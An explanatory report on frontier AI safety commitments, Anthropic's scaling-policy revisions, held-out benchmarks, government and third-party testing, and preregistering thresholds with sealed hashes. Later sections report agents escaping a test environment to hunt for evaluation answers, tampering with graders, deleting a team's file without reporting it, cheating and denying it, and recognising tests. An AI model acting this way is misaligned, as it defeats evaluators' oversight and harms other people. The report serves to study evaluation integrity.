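Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies each promised to write one. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. These companies are based in places as far apart as California, China and the United Arab Emirates, so the list included many of the rivals a cautious company might worry about.

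Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it had chosen them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Others were supposed to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the company would assess how much risk remained after its safeguards, and it could change its approach if it published its reasons. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments but expected that they would need regulation to back them up.

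The companies also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, noted that three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and it had advised Anthropic on its first RSP. Google DeepMind (2025) published a second version of its policy six days before the summit, and OpenAI (2025) published a progress report three days before it.

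When METR updated its comparison in March 2025, it counted twelve companies with published policies, including ten of the original sixteen. It listed none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. One of the ten, xAI, had only a draft ready for the summit. The company promised a finished version within three months but took about six.

Ten out of sixteen is fairly good for a promise with no penalty. The deadline probably helped, because anyone can check whether a company published a document on time. Checking whether the document would stop the company from doing anything is much harder. The promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model was more important, but no company had yet had to choose between keeping it and launching a product.

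### Anthropic drops the fixed tests

By October 2024, after a year under its policy, Anthropic had decided that the policy was too rigid. In version 2.0, it kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but rewrote most of the rules for deciding whether a model was dangerous.

The biggest change was to replace tests specified in advance with an affirmative case, a written argument that a model is far enough below a capability threshold. Staff must identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, run tests and explain the results. They must also show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get enough dangerous help from the model, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round of testing. If they can't make the case, Anthropic must act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

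The new rule improved on version 1.0 by putting the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. Under version 1.0, a model that failed three of five placeholder tasks counted as below the threshold for self-copying, even if everyone on the team had misgivings about it. The new rule also covered biological weapons, for which version 1.0 had no specified test.

But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are the people who must be convinced, and they make the final decision. They share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release but don't need a vote. The board still approves changes to the policy, but the policy no longer contains the tests. One reason Anthropic gave for removing them was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to practically approve each one in advance.

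Anthropic also extended the three-month testing interval, which it blamed for rushed tests, to six months. A fourfold increase in effective compute still triggered a full assessment, but Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with an informal forecast. It explained that the science of evaluation was too immature for it to know how large a buffer it had or needed. Dropping a number that nobody could measure was honest, but it also removed the reason for thinking that a fourfold interval was short enough.

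Staff would now match the effort expected of real attackers instead of spending a set 1% of training costs. This could easily lead to more thorough testing, since the 1% figure was arbitrary. The new standard is also much harder to check. An accountant could have confirmed that Anthropic spent 1%, but judging whether it tried as hard as a terrorist would requires knowing a good deal about both terrorists and language models.

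Version 2.0 also removed the numerical requirements from many of the safeguards. Version 1.0 had required at least dozens of hours of red-teaming per subject by world-class experts before the release of an ASL-3 model. The new version required red-teaming to show that attackers were highly unlikely to succeed consistently, but didn't specify the hours or the pass mark. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that they thought gave the same assurance. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if no such measures were available, which it considered unlikely. It would still pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

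Some of the new wording was more exact. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and defined one version of it as two years of normal progress in a single year. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. It also promised a yearly outside review of whether it was following its procedures, a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and notice to the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

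Anthropic described eleven notable changes in its changelog and gave reasons for most of them, so the revision was largely open, but it left out an important one. A new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic argued that its marginal risk, the extra danger from its own models, would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to act. A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to count rivals' models in its own favour and had allowed itself to depart from its commitments only for something like a rogue state, whereas an ordinary competitor could now be enough. The footnote was public, but a reader who relied on the changelog would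 have missed the change.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the new version a step backwards, mainly because Anthropic had replaced quantitative commitments with qualitative ones. An outsider who learned that a model had passed three of the five tasks could have said that version 1.0 required Anthropic to pause. Under version 2.0, that outsider can object only that the argument for safety is unconvincing, and Anthropic can respond that its chief executive accepted it.

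Anthropic was right that five placeholder tasks were a poor way to find out whether a model was dangerous. A careful argument from several kinds of evidence is better, provided that the people making it would accept a finding of danger. But SaferAI was right about the commitment, because the RSP was also supposed to reassure people who weren't sure Anthropic would accept such a finding, and an argument written after the results came in is worth much less to them.

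*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested a middle option of fixing the tolerable level of risk instead of the test. For example, if a company set its limit for ASL-4 at a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, its limit for ASL-3 would be 1 in a million. Such a limit would not go out of date when models learned to pass a particular test. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk from a new technology, so the company would have to judge its compliance using its own guess.

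Anthropic could more easily have kept the affirmative case and preregistered a fresh test plan for each model. It moved slightly in this direction when it promised, in another footnote, to describe "where possible" the test results that would show a model was no longer safe to keep under ASL-2. That promise would have bound the company more if it had appeared in the main text and omitted "where possible".

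### The first year's shortfalls

When it released version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully kept to version 1.0. In a log of the policy's history that Anthropic (2026) still maintains, the entry for October 2024 lists four shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline, having used the time to improve elicitation.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy with tasks it considered better, but did not update the policy, which on one reading it was required to do.
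- It ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one area, it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it followed them.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, which outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering. The list also shows the value of precise rules. The three-day delay could be identified only because Anthropic had set a deadline, and a promise to test "regularly" would not have provided one.

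The delay is the least worrying of the four. Weak elicitation is much worse, since a few missing techniques can matter as much as the number of tries did in the example of the five tasks. Anthropic did not say in the list which tests were affected or how much the scores might have risen. The replacement of the autonomy tasks raises a different problem, because Anthropic had begun to treat its fixed tests as optional before it officially gave them up. It declared the switch, as a careful medical researcher would, but in the same announcement that abolished the rule.

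Version 2.0 relaxed or removed the requirements behind all four shortfalls. This doesn't prove bad faith, because people tend to break badly designed rules, and such rules should change. But none of these rules had yet been very burdensome to follow. Anthropic still classed all its models as ASL-2, so the policy had not required it to hold back a launch, and the pressure on the rules came mostly from busy teams and imperfect tests.

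Readers also cannot tell whether the list is complete, because Anthropic itself looked for the lapses and judged how much each one mattered. The yearly outside review it promised in version 2.0 would at least let someone else look for future lapses, but only in procedure. Under the terms Anthropic set, the reviewer would not judge whether the company's conclusions about its models were correct.

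## Test questions the developer cannot see, from 2024

A developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model on them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score then means very little. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the developer hopes for a low score, it could train the model to refuse or fail those particular questions. The standard remedy in machine learning is a held-out test set, which someone else writes and keeps secret. This also partly answers Anthropic's complaint that good tests change too often to specify in a policy, because an outsider can change the questions without giving the developer a say.

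The best-documented held-out tests measure mathematics and puzzle-solving rather than danger. They are still a good guide to the problems of held-out safety tests, because developers badly want a particular result on both kinds.

### How a held-out test works

People outside the developer's organization write the questions. For FrontierMath, a test by the research group Epoch AI, more than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems that would typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, often a whole number.

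The outsider also runs the model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, every model gets the same instructions, can run Python code, and must finish within a million tokens (words or parts of words). Epoch has published twelve of the problems to show what the test is like, and normally reports scores only on the rest.

Unless the developer hands over the model itself, a tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where staff could in principle copy them from the logs. Some companies offer not to keep logs, but the tester has to trust them. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle tests for AI, uses a semi-private set of questions on commercial models and also has a fully private set. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports record scores only on these hidden sets.

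The tester can detect a leak by comparing a model's scores on questions the developer has seen with its scores on hidden questions of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the first set, it has probably learned some of the answers. A model may also look for answers itself. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

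Finally, the tester has to replace questions that leak, become too easy or turn out to be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Secrecy probably made this worse, because far fewer people could check the problems.

Test makers can avoid guarding a secret for years by using new or unsolved problems. First Proof used problems that no model had seen before (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Epoch AI made a public test from 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there were no answers to leak. Once people start publishing solutions, Epoch AI can compare models using only the problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

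### What repeated scoring gives away

A hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody copies a question. Suppose a developer can submit answer sheets for 50 multiple-choice questions it has never seen, each with four options, and learns only its total score. It begins by answering A to everything, then changes the first answer to B. If the total rises, the answer is B, and if it falls, the answer is A. If the total stays the same, the developer tries C to learn whether the answer is C or D. Each question takes at most two tries, so after at most 101 submissions, including the first, the developer can get full marks.

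Real developers submit models rather than answer sheets, which slows the leak. But suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model, each with a 25% chance of solving any given question on a 50-question test, and keeps the version with the best score. The best score will average about 36%, even though the versions are equally good. If the company then builds on that version and repeats the process, it will gradually fit its models to those 50 questions.

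The tester can prevent most of this by running each released model once, publishing only the total score, and keeping a second hidden set of questions for occasional checks. These measures don't work if the developer has a copy of the test.

### FrontierMath and o3

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. The mathematicians who wrote them had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% (Fortune, 2025).

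That same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the people who had written the problems did not know about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned held-out portion. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

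Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Even then, it did not explain who had access to the solutions until critics raised the matter.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and said his organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One commenter urged him to get that in writing, but one of the mathematicians replied that a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI was following it. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development.

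A promise not to train on the problems would have left a large gap anyway. Several commenters pointed out that a developer that holds the test can score hundreds of small experimental models on it and keep whichever changes help. This is the problem of the 20 versions again, but with no limit on their number, and it requires no training on the questions.

Besiroglu also said there was a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing this set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested o3 on the set, although he personally believed the score. In its clarification, Epoch said it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This was weaker protection than Besiroglu had described, because a company that can read the questions can pay mathematicians to answer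 them.

Epoch published its own results for the released version of o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that it had done worse than OpenAI originally stated. The gap could have several innocent explanations. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, and OpenAI may also have given the model more computing power. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power. OpenAI's figure of 25% may well have been accurate for a model that it never released to the public.

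Epoch's test could not settle whether OpenAI had misused its access, because OpenAI must have had the solutions to most of the 290 problems. The low score is still some evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the released model should have solved far more than a tenth of the problems if OpenAI had trained it on the solutions.

Epoch later made a better comparison using Tier 4, a harder set that then had 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of these problems with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-out problems (25%) and three of the problems OpenAI had (11%), which is the opposite of what a leak would produce. Eight solved problems are too few to prove much, but comparing scores on held-out and shared problems was the right way to check for a leak.

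### How little fifty questions can settle

A small hidden set is cheap to write and easy to guard, but it gives a blurred measurement. If a model solves a fraction p of n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 25% on 50 questions has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 37%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. For the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, the margin at the same score is about 19 points. The best model in First Proof solved 6 of 10 problems, with a margin of about 30 points.

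This becomes a safety problem when a developer ties a decision to a score. Suppose it promises stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 30% on 50 hidden questions. A model that would solve 35% of such questions in the long run still has about a 19% chance of scoring below 30%. The developer could then release the model without the safeguards and without breaking its promise. A lower threshold would reduce this risk but would also hold back more harmless models.

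### One hidden test, two scores

Even with a large hidden set, someone has to decide how to run the model. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's tests, is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by playing. The software around the model, called a harness, controls what it remembers from one move to the next and which tools it can use.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. A model can write notes to itself and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The foundation also has a "provider adapter", which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. With the adapter, the model keeps its private reasoning between moves and condenses the history of a long game instead of losing it.

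ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter on the same hidden games. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, its score fell as low as 17.5% with the standard harness but never below 96.7% with the adapter. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, the figure listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

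OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to this. It would certainly be misleading to compare that score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored with the standard harness. But the fair comparison, an increase from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, was impressive enough.

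The developer can also choose among runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that a draft OpenAI sent to reporters before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%. That matches the run at maximum reasoning effort in ARC Prize's table, while the 99.9% comes from a run at a lower setting. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that it was reporting the highest score at any effort. The difference hardly matters here, but on a noisier test the same practice could inflate a score considerably.

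Forlini also found that several other numbers in the announcement changed after OpenAI published it. OpenAI changed the FrontierMath score it gave for Anthropic's rival model from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% in little more than a day. It said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. Researchers at Stanford complained that OpenAI had not published the number of questions in one of its own tests, which measures how often a model makes things up. That number is needed to calculate a margin of error.

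ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled, which seems the best solution. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a model can do in practice. For a dangerous capability, the higher figure usually matters more, because an attacker will use whichever setup works best.

### Government tests before release

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous capabilities before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the US and UK bodies jointly tested models from both companies. Government testers can draw on official knowledge of weapons and hacking, and unlike commercial auditors, they aren't paid by the developer.

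Outside testers do depend on the developer for access. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises that developers "may" bring in outside assessors, at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful results. This leaves the developer to decide how long the testers get. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months. A few days may be enough to run a prepared list of questions, but not to discover that the model needed a different harness.

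A bad result can delay a release only if the developer decides to act on it. The UK institute is not a regulator, and the 2024 agreements gave its American counterpart no veto. A warning from either could still influence a developer, since a company that ignored it and then had an accident would look reckless, but only if the public found out about the warning. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 and declined to publish it. There is a good case for hiding test questions, but a much weaker one for hiding the rules about what happens after a model fails. If a government needed to keep a pass mark secret, it could publish a hash commitment, a short code that would let it prove later that it hadn't changed the mark.

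Government tests also become less useful as models improve. The UK institute's hardest cyber range, a mock corporate network for models to attack, has 12 tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, failed all of them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, from September, completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. These results were a clear warning, but the range can't measure how much more dangerous the next model is, because 12 is the highest possible score.

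### Gray Swan's public tracker

An outsider can test a model that is already on sale without the developer's permission. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It covers 17 tests and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's own researchers write the tests, keep the questions private and run new models as they come out. The company also promises to publish every result. If it does, neither Gray Swan nor the developers can withhold a bad score.

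One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that grades them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference large enough to detect even with a test of modest size.

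Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get around GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and obtain help with biological weapons works 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban a user who keeps trying, but the rate for one attempt still overstates how well the safeguards would hold up against a patient attacker.

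Gray Swan also has a conflict of interest. It advertises on its *Latest News* page that Anthropic and OpenAI use its security platform, and their models took the top seven places in the cheating test. This is a milder form of the problem in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. There is no sign that Gray Swan favoured anyone, and it says on the same page that every major frontier lab trusts it, so companies further down the list may be customers too. But readers can't check whether the test is fair, because the questions are kept private to stop developers from training on them.

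The tracker's biggest limitation is timing. It can warn customers about a model and embarrass its developer, but only after the model is out.

### Models that recognise a test

The model has to see the questions even if the developer cannot, and it may realise that they are a test. If it then behaves better than usual, or deliberately does worse, the score will be misleading even if the developer has been honest. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

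Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The figure for humans was 92%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the best model's score is probably higher now.

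The experiment measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they game them, but other testing has found that they do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, it caught all five frontier models it tested, and most would not admit to it when asked. This also makes Gray Swan's 0.8% harder to interpret, because it could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats, or that it rarely cheats when it suspects that someone is checking.

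New questions don't help much if they still look like test questions. Testers could make their scenarios more realistic, perhaps by copying the untidy files and half-finished instructions of real work, but this is expensive, and models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real work.

### Whether outsiders try hard enough

Developers reasonably object that outsiders often don't know how to get the best out of a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI turned on two memory settings it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from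 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

OpenAI was right about the settings, and ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its claim. The example should also worry anyone who relies on outside safety tests. If experienced testers can miss two-thirds of a model's ability at puzzle games, they could miss as much of its ability in hacking or biology, and a dangerous model would look safe.

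On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI wanted a high score, so it had a strong reason to look for the fault and publish the fix. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer has much less reason to tell the testers that their harness is holding the model back. A developer could commit in advance to giving outside testers its best harness, a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and enough time to use them. The testers would still find it hard to know whether they had received the best harness unless they could see how the developer's own staff ran the model. Embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's might be able to see this.

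## Recording thresholds in advance: registration, sealed hashes and escrow

Even if a developer can't see the test questions, someone still has to decide what score should count as dangerous and what the developer will do if its model reaches that score. The developer can record both decisions in advance by entering them in a dated public registry, publishing a hash (a code that locks in the text without revealing it), or leaving them with a third party.

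Researchers have preregistered a few AI safety studies, but apparently no developer has registered the threshold for a release decision. Anthropic has published thousands of sealed hashes, but for software flaws rather than safety thresholds. Escrow of thresholds is mainly an idea, though how far anyone has tried it is uncertain because a private agreement might leave no public trace.

### What an entry would contain

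A medical registry entry mainly has to record which outcome counts. An entry for an AI test needs more detail because a developer has more ways to influence the score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a long checklist in *Evaluation Cards*. They ask testers to register their thresholds, decision rules, expected results and allowed deviations before running a test, and to explain which results would lead to which actions. They also recommend an earlier registration, before anyone builds the test.

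An entry for an imaginary hacking test might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The final version from a named training run, with its refusals removed |
| Test | Version 3 of a set of 20 hacking tasks |
| Scoring | A task counts as solved if the model retrieves the hidden text |
| Elicitation budget | Ten tries per task, $500 of computing per try, and two weeks of engineers' time to improve the model's tools |
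| Threshold | Solving 40% of the tasks |
| Stopping rule | Run all 20 tasks, and repeat one only if equipment fails |
| Planned response | At 40% or above, no release until outside testers approve stronger safeguards |
| Allowed changes | Any change must be dated and explained before anyone sees a score |

Even the items that look minor can change a test's result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that a model scoring 90% on a test of social bias could score 99% on the same questions once the multiple-choice options were removed. The entry should also name the elicitation techniques, because there are many to choose from (AI Security Institute, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*). The institute has also warned against interpreting estimates of a model's cyber risk without considering the computing budget behind them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may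 be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*.

The stopping rule matters even if nobody changes the model. Suppose the model in the example has an even chance of solving each task, which puts it above the threshold. If the developer runs all 20 tasks, the model has a 13% chance of scoring below 40% by luck. If the developer can also check the score after ten tasks and stop if it is below 40%, the chance of a reassuring result rises to 22%. A flexible rule can still be good if it doesn't let the developer stop because the score is welcome. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the estimate is uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

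Registration is easier to game in AI than in medicine, where nobody can secretly run a ten-year heart trial and then register it. An AI developer can test a model's hacking ability over a weekend, see a score of 43%, and register a threshold of 50% on Monday. The entry would be correctly dated but worthless, because the developer already knew the result. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to hold the test questions until the developer has registered its plan.

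### Preregistered studies and proposed registries

The best example of a preregistered study of dangerous capabilities is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off. The researchers preregistered the primary outcome, completing three core tasks, and registered their statistical plan before unblinding the data.

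Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. A team could have emphasised the first result to reassure readers or the second to alarm them. Because Hong and colleagues had named their primary outcome, readers knew which result was the main one. The team also ran a later analysis, labelled post hoc, that combined all the tasks and suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely.

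Naming an outcome in advance leaves open how large an effect would be dangerous. Only nine people completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, so its main result was compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that researchers choose the smallest increase that would worry them, such as fivefold, and recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim safety, researchers would then have to show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. The laboratory trial is reassuring by a fivefold standard but inconclusive by a twofold one.

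Gringras preregistered a study on the Open Science Framework, a general-purpose site where researchers can deposit dated plans. The study compared six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, both alone and inside three kinds of software that split up or review their work. Gringras specified in advance that a change of less than two percentage points would count as negligible. Two kinds of software changed average safety scores by less than that, and the third lowered them by 7.3 points.

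Midway through the study, Gringras realised that the registered questions on flattery didn't test a safety property. Gringras added a new set in an addendum and kept the old questions as a comparison. This suggests that registration doesn't have to trap people in bad tests, since they can replace a test in a way that lets readers see both the mistake and the correction.

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Neither study involved a developer deciding whether to release its own model, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no working registry for tests that inform such decisions. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. The team includes staff of the European Commission's AI Office. *AI Model Registries* (2024) instead recommends national registries of the models themselves,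 with details such as size and training data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests in their model reports, which are published after testing.

Developers fall far short of even the standards for reporting tests after they are run. Reuel and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Their public tool leaves out commitments made before a test, because testers seldom publish any trace of them. Without a registry, outsiders have nowhere to look for such commitments.

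*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post about safety research in general, raised reasonable objections to a registry and concluded that it probably wasn't a very good idea. Many researchers would need to take part, checking the quality of the work would use up skilled people's time, and entries could reveal hazardous research. Leaving out the hazardous entries might not help, because a novice could look for the gaps. The first two objections are much weaker for dangerous-capability tests, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models and they release a limited number each year. The third is stronger, and is one reason to consider sealing some entries.

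### Sealing a threshold with a hash

A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code. A developer can therefore publish the code first and the text later.

Suppose a developer settles on a threshold of 40%.

1. It writes "No release at 40% or above on test version 3" and adds a random string of 32 characters.
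2. It runs the sentence and the string through a standard hash function, and publishes the resulting code.
3. It tests the model, which scores 43%.
4. It publishes the sentence and the string. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that the code matches the one published before the test.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) names the two properties that make a sealed hash work. The hash is hiding, because it reveals nothing about the text, and binding, because the developer can't later open it to show a different text. *Trust but Verify* (2021), which applies the same method to traffic data, compares making the commitment to handing over a locked box.

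The random string prevents people from working out the threshold from its hash by trial and error. There are only 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100, so without the string, anyone who guessed the wording could hash all 101 versions almost instantly and find the match. If each of the string's 32 characters can be any of 16 symbols, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible strings for each percentage. A computer trying a trillion a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all.

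A developer can still seal several thresholds. It could publish separate hashes for 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, test the model, get 43%, and reveal the 60% threshold as though it were the only one. Dishonest stock tipsters do much the same when they send different predictions to different people. A registry can prevent this by allowing one entry per test and per model, and by counting the test as failed if the developer never reveals the threshold behind a hash. The registry's operator would also have to check whether "version 3" and "version 3.1" were the same test.

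A sealed text may also be useless, because the developer could have promised to halt at 100%, or to "consider appropriate action", and nobody would find out until it was too late to object. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows how someone can commit to a secret rule and then prove facts about it without revealing it. For example, a developer might prove that its threshold was below 50% while keeping the exact figure secret. The paper is about the theory of designing rules for auctions and similar settings, so its use for AI thresholds is only a possibility.

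### Anthropic's sealed vulnerabilities

There appears to be no public case of a developer sealing a safety threshold, but Anthropic has used hashes to seal documents about software flaws. By April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, most of which nobody had fixed yet. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published the hashes of 15 documents to prove that they knew of the flaws without revealing them to criminals. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They didn't describe adding a random string to the documents before hashing them, but this may be unnecessary because a long technical report is much harder to guess than a percentage.

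They acknowledged that a hash proves little, because the files "could be empty" and the hash would still show that Anthropic had them on that date.

The programme grew into a public ledger, which Anthropic (2026) reported had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Under the rules in *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026), the company never removes a hash, and if it edits the details of a finding, it must create a new hash and mark the old one as withdrawn. After opening an entry, it publishes the text so that anyone can check that it matches the hash.

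The same rules would be too weak for safety thresholds. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, outsiders see only the hash and the date. That is harmless for a duplicate bug report, but a developer with four sealed thresholds could withdraw the three it didn't like. The dates also come from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Someone else would have to record the date for a threshold, because the purpose is to prove that the hash came before the score.

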